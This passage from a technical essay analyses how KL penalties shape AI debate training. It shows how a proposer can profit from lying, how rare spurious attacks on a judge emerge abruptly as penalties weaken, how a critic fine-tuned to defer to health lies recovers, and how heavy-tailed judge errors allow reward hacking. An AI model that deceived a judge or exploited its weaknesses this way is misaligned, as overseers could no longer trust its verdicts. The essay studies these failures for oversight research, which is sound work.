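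The less often the critic's reference finds the flaw, the further a developer must lower the critic's penalty, λ_C. If the reference finds it one time in a thousand, λ_C has to fall to about 0.117, half the earlier threshold. Ortega and Braun suggest reading 1/λ as the number of samples a player draws before keeping the best, but the two can scale very differently. A critic that samples from its reference and keeps its most damaging critique needs 17 samples to deter lying when each has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and 337 when the chance is one in a thousand. Lowering the penalty looks much less demanding, but it works only if the critic produces the rare critique during training.

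Pásztor and colleagues weight the second speaker's updates more heavily than the first speaker's to help the second speaker keep up. They tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10, and their best configuration used 5. A critic that learns too slowly would give the proposer weak replies, much as a heavily penalised critic does.

### An anchored proposer and a free critic

Now put the penalty on the proposer, with λ_P = 0.2 and a reference that gives correct and wrong answers equally often. The formula for its policy implies

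ln(x_correct/x_wrong) = (w_correct − w_wrong)/λ_P.

Only the difference between the two win rates matters. Three critics give very different results:

| Critic | Correct answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Proposer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 30% | 95% |
| Free, using any attack that works, sound or not | 30% | 10% | 73% |
| Free, with one spurious attack that beats everything | 10% | 10% | 50% |

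A low win rate does not by itself make the proposer less accurate. If a critic lowered the win rates of both answers in the first row by 20 points, the proposer would lose more debates but still be correct 95% of the time. In the second row, the correct answer still wins three times as often as the wrong one, but the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 20, so the penalty keeps the proposer much closer to its reference. Reducing λ_P to about 0.067 would restore the 95%. No reduction would help in the last row, where even a proposer with no penalty would gain nothing by being correct.

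Arcadia Alignment makes the related point that training can improve the proposer without making the judge more accurate, provided that the judge's verdicts are informative on average. In the last row, the verdicts are no longer informative on average. A real critic might not find an attack that beats every proposal, but critics told never to concede do allege flaws that are not there.

Loosening the critic therefore has opposite effects in the two cases, and both can occur in a single example. Suppose the win rates from the anchored-critic case and the proposer's penalty of 0.2 stay the same, and the critic's reference policy makes a spurious attack one time in ten thousand. Any answer wins only 10% of the time against that attack.

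| Critic's penalty strength | Correct answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Proposer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 13% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

As the penalty weakens, the critic first learns to find real flaws and later learns the spurious attack. The best penalty strength is in between, at about 0.09. This strength works because the reference finds the real flaw 200 times as often as it makes the spurious attack, and because the spurious attack gains the critic less against a correct answer than finding the flaw does against a wrong one. If the reference did each 2% of the time, no penalty strength on the critic would get the proposer above 72% correct. A KL penalty on the critic can protect correct answers only to the extent that the reference already makes sound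 criticisms more often than spurious ones.

### When the proposer profits from the critic's penalty

In simultaneous play, a debater can ignore its opponent's penalty. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) can therefore credit each player with the other's penalty, which keeps its game between two language-model policies symmetric. But a proposer that moves first can choose a proposal that forces the critic far from its reference policy.

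If the proposer gets credit for the critic's penalty, the value of proposal i is no longer w_i but

v_i = w_i + λ_C · KL(c(·|i) ‖ ρ_C(·|i)) = −λ_C · ln Σ_j ρ_C(j|i) · exp(−A_ij/λ_C).

This is the soft minimum again, now calculated separately for each proposal. The credit keeps the game zero-sum because the critic's penalty is added to the proposer's payoff, but it also gives the proposer a reason to lie. In the anchored-critic case, a free proposer with this credit keeps giving the wrong answer until λ_C falls to about 0.137, compared with 0.235 without it. At λ_C = 0.15, the critic finds the flaw 68% of the time, so the wrong answer wins 32% of debates. The critic's penalty adds 0.31, bringing the proposer's total to 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a correct answer, which wins nearly twice as often.

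The credit is largest for proposals whose best criticism is unlikely under the critic's reference policy, such as those with obscure flaws or an unfamiliar format. It disappears if the critic is unconstrained, because the critic's penalty is then zero, and it has no effect if the critic's penalty is the same for every proposal.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) gives two ways to add a penalty to a sequential game, both meant to make learning converge instead of cycle. In the zero-sum version, each player gains what the other loses to its penalty, as above. The guaranteed speed of convergence in this version depends on the situation that a player's opponent brings about least often, so a critic may learn very slowly how to answer a wrong proposal that it seldom sees.

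The other version charges each player only for its own departures, but divides the charge by the probability that the other players' moves lead to that point. On average, the critic's total penalty no longer depends on what the proposer does, which removes the proposer's incentive to provoke it. But the division raises the critic's effective penalty strength to λ_C/x_i, so the critic has less freedom against rarer proposals. With λ_C = 0.1, the critic would answer a lie told one time in ten as if its penalty strength were 1, and the lie would win 77% of the time. At equilibrium, a free proposer in the anchored-critic case would lie about 43% of the time, because a lie told less often would win more often than the truth. With an ordinary penalty of the same strength and no credit, the proposer would never lie.

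Published methods differ on whether later penalties count toward the value of earlier moves, and the papers often don't discuss the choice. Ortega and Braun include later penalties, as do Chen and colleagues in their games of several rounds. Jacob and colleagues count only each player's own penalty, and Arcadia Alignment scores proposals by the judge's verdict alone. Pásztor and colleagues' stated objective credits the Leader with the Follower's penalty, but the reward in their proof and the gradient they use in training leave it out. Their formula for the Leader's policy therefore solves the problem without that credit. The omission probably mattered little in their experiments, where the best penalty strength was 0.001 and even a 20-nat departure by the Follower would have added only 0.02 to the Leader's objective.

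A developer could also introduce the credit by accident. If the critic's reward already has its KL penalty subtracted, as in older recipes, giving the proposer the negative of that reward adds the critic's penalty to the proposer's reward. Calculating the proposer's reward from the verdict alone avoids this. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but if both penalties are positive, it still has exactly one solution by backward induction, because the critic has a single best reply to each proposal and the proposer has a single best policy given those replies.

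## Equilibrium when the two debaters have different reference policies

A strong KL penalty leaves a debater about as exploitable as its reference policy. Strengthening the penalty on the honest debater therefore helps when its reference is already hard to beat, because it prevents training from making the debater easier to beat, but if the reference is honest and overlooks certain flaws, the debater will keep overlooking them. The opponent's reference matters too, because an honest debater that trains against an opponent with fixed habits learns to rely on those habits.

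### One opponent, two honest references

In the inspection game, where the honest debater has to guess which of two places hides a flaw, its maximin policy is to check each place half the time, which guarantees 50%. Suppose now that the training opponent has a penalty strength of 1 and a reference that hides the flaw in the first place 80% of the time. With p and q again standing for how often the honest debater checks the first place and how often the opponent hides the flaw there, the equilibrium conditions are

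ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[ρ_H(first)/ρ_H(second)] + (2q − 1)/λ_H

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln 4 − (2p − 1).

The table gives the solutions for two honest debaters. One has an even reference policy, which is the maximin policy. The other's reference policy checks the first place only 10% of the time.

| Honest debater's penalty strength | Even reference: win rate in training | Even reference: guaranteed win rate | 10% reference: win rate in training | 10% reference: guaranteed win rate |
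|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 7% | 61% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 19% | 52% | 47% |
| 1 | 56% | 37% | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 52% | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| growing without limit | 50% | 50% | 18% | 10% |

Raising the penalty strength from 0.25 to 1 for the honest debater, which has the even reference, lifts its guaranteed win rate from 19% to 37%. The opponent's penalty keeps it in the habit of using the first place, so the honest debater wins more by checking there. The weaker the honest debater's penalty, the more it checks the first place, and the more it loses to a later opponent that uses the second. The same increase in penalty strength lowers its win rate in training from 61% to 56%, so a developer who picked the penalty by training results would pick the more exploitable debater.

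The same increase in λ_H has the opposite effect on the debater with the 10% reference, lowering its guaranteed win rate from 47% to 19%, because the stronger penalty holds it closer to a reference that neglects the first place. The 47% at λ_H = 0.25 is also partly luck, because the opponent's bias happens to draw the honest debater towards the first place. The two biases cancel exactly at λ_H ≈ 0.27. Against a training opponent with an even reference and the same penalty of 1, this debater would guarantee only 24% at λ_H = 0.25.

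The opponent's reference has this influence only because the opponent is penalised for leaving it. If the opponent's penalty strength were 0.05 instead of 1, the debater with the even reference would guarantee a 47% win rate at λ_H = 0.25. If the opponent had no penalty, that debater would stay at its reference and guarantee 50% whatever its own penalty, since no other policy guarantees more and every other policy incurs a penalty.

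### How far training can move the guarantee

A short derivation shows how much the honest debater's reference determines. Let x be its equilibrium policy and y its opponent's. By the best-reply formula, ln[x_i/ρ_H(i)] equals (Ay)_i/λ_H plus a constant that is the same for every move. Multiplying by x_i − ρ_H(i) and summing over moves removes the constant and gives

KL(x ‖ ρ_H) + KL(ρ_H ‖ x) = (x − ρ_H)ᵀAy / λ_H.

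Let d be the total probability that training has shifted from some moves to others. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is at most d/λ_H. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, makes each divergence on the left at least 2d². Therefore 4d² ≤ d/λ_H, and d is at most 1/(4λ_H). Shifting that much probability changes the win rate against any given opponent move by at most d, so

|guaranteed win rate of x − guaranteed win rate of ρ_H| ≤ 1/(4λ_H).

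This bound does not depend on the opponent. At λ_H = 1, training can raise or lower the guarantee by at most 25 points. In the table, the guarantee fell by 13 points for the even reference and rose by 9 for the other. At λ_H = 4, the limit is 6 points.

A penalty strong enough to rule out serious damage therefore also rules out serious improvement, so a developer who wants the protection has to find a good reference policy first. At λ_H = 0.25 and below, the bound is useless because it allows a change of 100 points or more. The effective strength estimated earlier for a recent training recipe, roughly 0.015, is far below that. When the penalty is that weak, a good reference policy doesn't ensure a good outcome by itself, and the outcome depends on the game and the training opponent.

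### The magnet theorem and its conditions

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, prove a bound that takes both players' references into account. They study programs that start a game with a strategy computed in advance and keep training during play. Their "magnet" is a reference policy. If both players have penalty strength η and the pair of magnets has exploitability ε, then the exploitability of the regularised equilibrium is at most

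ε + R · √(4ε/η),

where R is the largest payoff in absolute value. In debate, subtracting 50% from every win rate changes nothing about the game and makes R at most ½, so the bound becomes ε + √(ε/η). Suppose the magnets have an exploitability of one point. The equilibrium can then have at most 11 points at η = 1, and at most 21 at η = 0.25. If ε is zero, the equilibrium is the pair of magnets at every strength.

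The exploitability of a pair of policies is the sum of the two players' individual exploitabilities, so the pair can be exploitable even if the honest debater's reference is a maximin policy. In the inspection game, the even reference has zero exploitability, but the opponent's 80% reference contributes 30 points. With both strengths at 1, the theorem's upper bound on the equilibrium's exploitability is 85 points. The actual figure is 38, about a third of which comes from the honest debater. A developer who has tested the honest debater's reference but not its training opponent's does not know ε.

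The theorem assumes one strength for both players, but the proof doesn't depend on that. It derives a separate inequality for each player and then adds them. Keeping two strengths through the same steps gives

λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H) + λ_O · KL(y ‖ ρ_O) ≤ ε.

The honest debater's divergence from its reference is therefore at most ε/λ_H, however weak the opponent's penalty is.

The condition that the magnets stay fixed matters more. Kubicek and colleagues tested it in rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies. They started from strategies with an exploitability below 0.02 and retrained each player as if the other would keep its starting strategy. With a fixed magnet, the retrained player stayed close to equilibrium. When the magnet moved with the player's policy, the player gradually approached a best response to the assumed opponent, which a different opponent could exploit heavily.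 Weakening a fixed magnet in rock-paper-scissors had a similar effect. These results match the even-reference columns of the table and suggest that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy during training removes this protection.

The theorem also applies to probabilities over complete strategies or whole sequences of moves, not to policies that set probabilities at each decision separately. It covers a debate in which each side makes one speech without seeing the other's, if each complete speech counts as a single move. It covers debates over several rounds only if the penalty is defined over whole sequences of moves. Kubicek and colleagues note that methods of this kind still perform well in large games that the theory doesn't cover.

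Experiments by Kubicek and colleagues also show that a poor reference policy can limit how much a player improves. They used a card-bidding game, a simplified poker and a tiny version of Battleship, and started each player from an early, middle or late stage of training. Retraining with a fixed magnet improved the most exploitable strategies, but another method generally improved them more. That method protects the player by giving its opponent a hypothetical option to take a fixed payoff instead of playing on, so the player cannot rely on what the opponent did earlier. Kubicek and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fixed magnet, which held the player near a weak strategy.

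### A critic that starts out deferring to lies

Language models can have blind spots of this kind even when they know the right answer. In a 2026 experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues built a critic that accepted false claims about health, then measured how well reinforcement learning corrected it. A fixed proposer answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and lied on half of them. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, read each answer and agreed or disagreed.

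To create the blind spot, they prompted the original model to be uncritical of health claims, then fine-tuned it on its responses with the prompt removed. They kept only questions that the critic model could answer correctly on its own, so that it would not defer because of a lack of knowledge. The fine-tuned model caught 8% of lies about health, compared with 56% for the original model.

The judge rewarded every correct verdict and penalised every wrong one, except that when the critic agreed with a lie about health, the judge penalised it only with probability c. Brown and colleagues set c to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Catching the lie earned 1 and agreeing with it earned 1 − c on average, so catching it was the better choice at every value of c. They also used a variant of GRPO that learns from groups of samples in which every answer is wrong. Standard GRPO would have learned nothing from a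 critic that always agreed.

Recovery was slow even under the perfect judge. In the last three measurements of a 6,380-step run, the critic caught 58%, 64% and 74% of the lies. A critic that started from the original model had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the two critics grew as the judge became weaker. Two language-model judges had about the same effect as artificial judges with matching values of c, or a slightly worse one.

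This experiment shows the effect of a model's initial weights, not of a KL penalty, whose strength it did not vary. Initial weights slow a critic's learning, whereas a KL penalty changes the policy it converges to. Under the perfect judge, the critic was still improving when training stopped, so more training might have closed the gap. A KL penalty towards the deferring model would have left a permanent gap.

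A rough calculation shows how large that gap could be. Suppose the critic had a KL penalty of strength 0.25 and caught lies equally often on every question. Catching a lie earns c more than deferring, so training under the penalty would multiply the reference policy's odds of catching it by exp(c/0.25). The table gives the detection rate where training would settle.

| Judge | Reference: deferring critic (8%) | Reference: original model (56%) |
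|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 11% | 66% |
| c = 0.3 | 22% | 81% |
| c = 0.5 | 39% | 90% |
| c = 1.0 | 83% | 99% |

A weak judge makes the choice of reference policy much more important. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any such penalty, but could not separate the effect of the smaller average penalty for deferring from the effect of the reward's randomness. They also tested only one small critic with one artificial blind spot. A reference policy with a natural blind spot might recover faster or slower, depending on how closely the missing skill relates to skills that training rewards.

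### Which side do existing references favour?

A debater's reference policy is usually a commercial model or something close to one, and developers tune such models on human feedback to be helpful and honest. That tuning may help the debater with the true answer, because it makes persuasive falsehoods rare in the reference policy. If so, the debater defending the false answer is more constrained in many debate experiments, even when the experimenters treat both sides identically.

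The best-known positive result on debate is open to this objection. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story, but a tool marked quotations that appeared in the text. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words.

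To vary the debaters' strength without training them, the experimenters used best-of-n, which draws several arguments and keeps the one that a preference model rates most persuasive. For some debaters they also had a model criticise and revise drafts. This produced 20 debaters built on several language models, which met in a tournament on 291 questions. Khan and colleagues computed Elo ratings from the results, with separate ratings for arguing the correct and the incorrect answer. (On this scale, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time.)

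Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. With the strongest debaters, which chose among 16 drafts, language-model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result might not hold for deceptive models, because the models they used had been tuned on human feedback and had "a propensity for honesty". They also found that debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded. They made this less frequent by adjusting the prompts and choosing wrong answers that the story made fairly plausible.

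Equal optimisation can still favour one side, as best-of-n sampling shows. With 16 drafts, no argument can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference. Suppose the reference produces a winning argument for the correct answer one time in five, but a winning argument for the wrong answer only one time in a thousand. At least one of 16 drafts will contain the honest argument 97% of the time and the dishonest one 1.6% of the time. More drafts would then help the honest debater far more at first because its winning arguments are more common under the reference, whether or not lies are intrinsically harder to defend. Fine-tuning the dishonest debater so that its best arguments became common would remove much of this advantage.

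Some of Khan and colleagues' other results count against the simplest version of this objection. They tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Optimisation helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and made judges less accurate. The tuned models could therefore produce persuasive falsehoods, which could be found by choosing among drafts. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a consultant with the correct answer has little room to improve. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication without best-of-n, Fleming found that such a consultant persuaded the judge on 39 of 40 questions. Consultancy also has no opponent to rebut a falsehood, so these results don't show how often the models could produce one that survives a debate.

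When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. In 26%, the honest debater failed to respond adequately to its opponent. Even a reference policy that favours honesty can therefore have weaknesses that a strong penalty would preserve. The quotation tool probably also contributed to the honest side's advantage. Judges were less accurate without it, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up.

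A direct test would replace the tuned models with ones that have no training in honesty. The experimenters tried the base version of GPT-4, but it followed instructions too poorly to debate. Fleming planned to run the test with an untuned Llama model but could not get it to work in time. In the replication with GPT-4 Turbo, the judge was correct in 33 of 40 cases with debate and 16 of 40 without, which supports the original finding but does not resolve the objection.

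### Debaters that argue against their own beliefs

Researchers can also study the influence of the reference policy by using questions that have no agreed answer. If a model still wins more often when it defends the view it already holds, truth probably doesn't fully explain the advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran this test with four models on moral dilemmas and contested opinions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked each model for its view several times, reworded the questions, and discarded every question on which any model's answer changed, which left 145 of 300. Each pair of models then debated every remaining question, with a weaker model as judge.

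All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own views. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the honest side's advantage grew with a debater's overall strength, but Carro and colleagues found no such pattern. When the two sides spoke in turn, the gap was fairly small both for the strongest model, o3, and for one of the two weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Tuning evidently did not prevent the models from writing good arguments against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare arguments by the same model without knowing which view the model held. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

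The judge's own opinions may also explain this result. When both sides argued simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. The judge and the debaters had probably been tuned towards similar values, and many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, had an answer that most people would give. A debater defending its own view would then often be defending the judge's view too. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that tuning constrains liars, but it shows that a debater can have an advantage that doesn't come from being right or from arguing well.

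If tuning does make strong lies rare, a KL penalty adds to the effect during training. Suppose both debaters start from the same tuned model, which produces a weak lie 200 times as often as a strong one. At λ_O = 0.1, this affects the opponent's choice between the two lies as much as lowering the strong lie's win rate by 0.1 · ln 200, or 53 percentage points. The opponent will hardly ever use the strong lie unless it wins far more often than the weak one, so the honest debater gets little practice in answering it. Whether the honest debater can answer it later then depends mostly on whether its own reference policy already could.

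## How much a less constrained opponent can take from a fixed debater

Once a developer freezes the honest debater's policy, a new opponent can beat it more often than a maximin policy would allow, for two reasons. The debater's own KL penalty may have kept it away from its maximin policy, or its training opponent may have been too constrained to use the new opponent's attacks. A short derivation bounds each loss. In the invented game below, the training opponent's penalty causes most of the loss. The honest debater guarantees a 68% win rate after training against a free opponent but only 21% against a moderately penalised one, with its own penalty the same in both cases.

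### A bound with two terms

Let x̂ be the honest debater's policy at the regularised equilibrium, x* a maximin policy and v the guaranteed win rate of x*. An unpenalised opponent cannot do better against a fixed policy than by always playing the single move that works best against it, so we only need W_j, the rate at which x̂ wins against each move j.

In training, the honest debater maximised S(x) − λ_H · KL(x ‖ ρ_H). Here S(x), the soft minimum, is the lowest total of win rate and opponent's penalty that any opponent policy can reach against x. An opponent that always made move j would incur a penalty of λ_O · ln(1/ρ_O(j)), so

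S(x̂) ≤ W_j + λ_O · ln(1/ρ_O(j)).

The opponent's penalty is never negative, so S(x*) is at least v. And because x̂ is the policy that training selected, it scores at least as well as x* does:

S(x̂) − λ_H · KL(x̂ ‖ ρ_H) ≥ v − λ_H · KL(x* ‖ ρ_H).

Putting these together gives, for every opponent move j,

W_j ≥ v − λ_H · [KL(x* ‖ ρ_H) − KL(x̂ ‖ ρ_H)] − λ_O · ln(1/ρ_O(j)).

The λ_H term measures the effect of the honest debater's own anchor. It equals the penalty the debater avoided by stopping short of its maximin policy, and it is zero if the debater reached that policy. It can also be negative. In the inspection game, a debater with an even reference starts at its maximin policy and leaves it to exploit a biased training opponent, so the whole loss comes from the other term.

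The λ_O term accounts for the fixed debater having rarely or never faced move j in training. It grows as the training opponent's penalty becomes stronger and as the move becomes rarer under that opponent's reference. If many wordings of an attack work equally well, ρ_O(j) can stand for their combined probability. If the reference gives the attack zero probability, the logarithm is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however weak the penalty.

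The deployment opponent's penalty and reference appear nowhere in the formula, so the bound holds against an opponent with no penalty at all.

### A rare attack and its refutation

Suppose the opponent can make a plain argument or use an attack that exploits a weakness of the judge. The honest debater can give its routine reply or a refutation prepared for the attack. The refutation does slightly worse than the routine reply against a plain argument, because it uses words to answer a point nobody has raised. The entries are the honest debater's win rates.

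| | Opponent: plain argument | Opponent: attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest debater: routine reply** | 90% | 20% |
| **Honest debater: refutation** | 85% | 80% |

The maximin policy is always to refute, which guarantees 80%. But the honest debater's reference refutes only 1% of the time, and the opponent's reference uses the attack one time in 10,000. Let r be how often the honest debater refutes and a how often the training opponent attacks. With λ_H fixed at 0.1, the equilibrium conditions are

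ln[r/(1 − r)] = −ln 99 + (0.65a − 0.05)/0.1

ln[a/(1 − a)] = −ln 9,999 + (0.7 − 0.65r)/λ_O.

| Opponent's penalty strength in training | Opponent attacks | Honest debater refutes | Win rate in training | Guaranteed win rate | Two-term bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 100% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 93% | 72% | 65% | 63% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 32% | 56% | 39% | none |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 84% | 21% | none |
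| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 90% | 20% | none |

At λ_O = 0.1, the honest debater does meet the attack in about one training debate in eleven and loses most of those debates, but it still hardly learns to refute. Refuting gains 60 points when the opponent uses the attack and loses 5 when it doesn't, so at this frequency it gains only 1 point on average, too little to move a penalised debater away from its reference. The training win rate is 84%, much higher than the 68% in the top row, but the guarantee is less than a third of the top row's.

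Removing the honest debater's own penalty would barely help. With λ_H = 0 and λ_O still at 0.1, the honest debater would refute about 4% of the time and guarantee 23%. If it refuted more often, the penalised opponent would attack less, and refuting would no longer be worthwhile. Removing the opponent's penalty instead, while keeping the honest debater's, raises the guarantee to 68%.

The top row again depends on the free opponent finding the attack. An opponent that samples its moves from this reference would produce the attack about once in 10,000 attempts, or once in 625 groups of 16 samples.

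### Rare attacks appear at a threshold

Between λ_O = 0.1 and λ_O = 0.05, the attack goes from occasional to usual. The best-reply formula explains why the change is so abrupt. If the reference makes an attack with probability q, and the attack lowers the honest debater's win rate by g compared with the opponent's other moves, the penalised opponent attacks with odds of roughly

q · exp(g/λ_O) = exp(g/λ_O − ln(1/q)).

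The odds reach one to one when λ_O falls to about g/ln(1/q). The attack in the game takes 70 points from the routine reply, so its threshold is 0.7/9.2, or about 0.076. For an attack with the same effect, the threshold would be 0.15 if its reference probability were one in a hundred, and 0.038 if it were one in a hundred million.

The rarer an attack is under the reference, the more abruptly the opponent starts using it as the penalty falls. For example, the reference might give an attack a probability of e^−100 if it depends on one particular wording that runs to 100 tokens at 1 nat each. With g = 0.7, the threshold is then 0.007. An opponent with a penalty strength 10% above the threshold uses the attack about once in 9,000 debates, and one with a strength 10% below uses it almost every time. A developer who lowered the penalty gradually might therefore see no sign of the attack until shortly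 before the opponent began using it in almost every debate.

The formula can also be used to find which attacks a given penalty keeps rare. At the effective strength of about 0.015 estimated earlier for a recent training recipe, an attack worth 70 points stays rare if its reference probability is below about e^−47. The attack in the game has a far higher reference probability, so it would appear, but a long, unusual argument with few equally good variants might not.

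The honest debater's own penalty handicaps the refutation by 0.1 · ln 99, or 46 points, so the refutation becomes its usual reply only if the attack appears in more than 78% of training debates. But as refutations become more common, the attack gains less and the penalised opponent uses it less. When both conditions are solved together, λ_O has to fall to about 0.036 before the honest debater refutes the attack half the time. That is less than half the value at which the attack would become common against the routine reply. Between those two values, the honest debater often faces the attack but usually fails to refute it.

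### Where the bound is loose, and published bounds for equal penalties

The two-term bound works well in the top rows of the table but fails in the lower ones, where it falls below zero. At λ_O = 0.1, it gives −58%, while the true figure is 21%. At equilibrium, W_j equals S(x̂) − λ_O · ln(ŷ_j/ρ_O(j)) exactly, where ŷ_j is how often the training opponent made move j. The bound replaces ŷ_j with 1, as if the opponent always attacked, which accounts for 24 of the 79 points between the bound and the true figure. Most of the rest arises because the derivation uses only the fact that x̂ scores at least as well in training as x*. Here it scored far better (0.89 against 0.39), since always refuting would have incurred a large penalty and gained almost nothing.

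The bound is also loose for common moves, though less so. In the inspection game, with both penalty strengths at 0.25 and an opponent whose reference policy hides the flaw evenly, the bound is 27% and the true guarantee is 38%.

Published bounds mostly assume the same penalty strength for both players. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) study players with equal strength τ and uniform reference policies. They bound the total exploitability of the two equilibrium policies by τ · (ln A + ln B), where A and B are the numbers of moves available to the two players. The two-term bound reduces to the same expression in this setting, because with uniform references KL(x* ‖ ρ_H) is at most ln A and ln(1/ρ_O(j)) is ln B. Their result is stronger here because it limits the sum of both players' losses, while the two-term bound limits only one player's.

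*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) also uses equal entropy penalties. It shows that the regularised equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to the penalty strength. Its argument, which is more general and a little cruder, is that if two games' payoffs never differ by more than δ, an equilibrium of one is within 2δ of being an equilibrium of the other. When both players have A moves, entropy penalties of strength ε change the payoff by at most ε · ln A, so the error is at most 2ε · ln A, the same figure as before.

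Uniform references make these bounds look better than they would in debate. If both references in the attack game were uniform, strengths of λ_H = 0.1 and λ_O = 0.05 would guarantee the honest debater 79%. With the lopsided references, the same strengths guarantee it 39%. Counting moves doesn't give a useful bound for language models either, because ln B is about 1,700 for 150-token speeches with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

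The magnet theorem of Kubicek and colleagues doesn't need uniform references, and its bound tightens as the penalty gets stronger, while the two-term bound loosens. In the attack game the two references have a combined exploitability of 69 points, mostly because the honest debater's reference almost never refutes. At a common strength of 0.1, the theorem's bound on exploitability is more than 300 points, so both bounds are useless at that strength.

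These results describe a policy that has reached equilibrium, but a developer may freeze one that has not. If the frozen policy differs from x̂ by shifting a share d of its probability between moves, it can lose up to d more. How quickly d shrinks depends on what the players observe. Fiegel and colleagues consider players who see only their own results and whose current policies, not just their averages, must approach equilibrium. Exploitability then cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) in the number of games T, so halving it can take 16 times as many games instead of the usual four. When an opponent is close to its equilibrium policy, all of a player's sensible moves are nearly equal in value, so the player learns little from its results. Fiegel and colleagues note that observing the other player's moves would allow the usual rate, and debaters do read each other's speeches.

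### What a KL limit on the new opponent buys

So far the deployment opponent has been unconstrained. A developer who runs both debaters might instead keep the new opponent within k nats of its reference, although the developer cannot impose this limit on an outside attacker. By Pinsker's inequality, the opponent can then shift at most √(k/2) of its probability. Since verdicts lie between 0 and 1, its win rate against a fixed debater can exceed its reference's by at most √(k/2). This caps the gain at 10 percentage points for a limit of 0.02 nats and at 50 for 0.5 nats, but the bound no longer restricts the gain at 2 nats or more.

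This cap is close to the true value for moves that the reference makes often. If the reference makes a move that always wins half the time and one that always loses the other half, shifting 10 percentage points of probability to the winning move takes almost exactly 0.02 nats. The same shift toward a rare attack takes much more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence of a policy that makes a rare output a fraction α of the time as α · ln(α/q), where q is the output's reference probability. The exact values below are for the attack in the game against a debater that always gives its routine reply.

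| How often the opponent attacks | Divergence from its reference | Points taken from the honest debater | Points per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 nats | 0.7 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.60 nats | 7 | 12 |
| 50% | 3.9 nats | 35 | 9 |
| 100% | 9.2 nats | 70 | 7.6 |

At 0.60 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a gain of up to 55 points, but the attack gains 7. The last row also recovers the threshold for rare attacks. Constant attacking gains 7.6 points per nat, so the gain outweighs its KL penalty only if λ_O is below 0.076.

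A KL limit is therefore a fairly good defence against an attack that the reference almost never makes if the attack must be used all the time to do harm, but a poor one if the opponent can choose when to attack. Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts. An opponent that kept to its reference on 99% of questions and always attacked on the remaining 1% would average only 0.092 nats, but would take the full 70 points on the questions it attacked. If those are the questions where a wrong answer matters most, the average divergence is a poor measure of the harm.

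### Judges with heavy-tailed errors

Pinsker's cap also relies on rewards that lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues study unbounded rewards that are the sum of an output's true quality and an error. Their result depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

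The construction raises the probability of rewards above some very high level t to about c/t, for a constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c, while the divergence from the reference approaches zero as t grows. Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to 0.5% adds about 10 to the average, with a divergence of 0.04 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.0005% also adds about 10, with a divergence of 0.00007 nats. Such a policy matches the reference almost all the time, so if true quality is light-tailed, its average quality is hardly any better. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

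With light tails, a small divergence can bring only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best penalised policy without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. It seems especially doubtful in debate, where the opponent searches for arguments that are both wrong and convincing.

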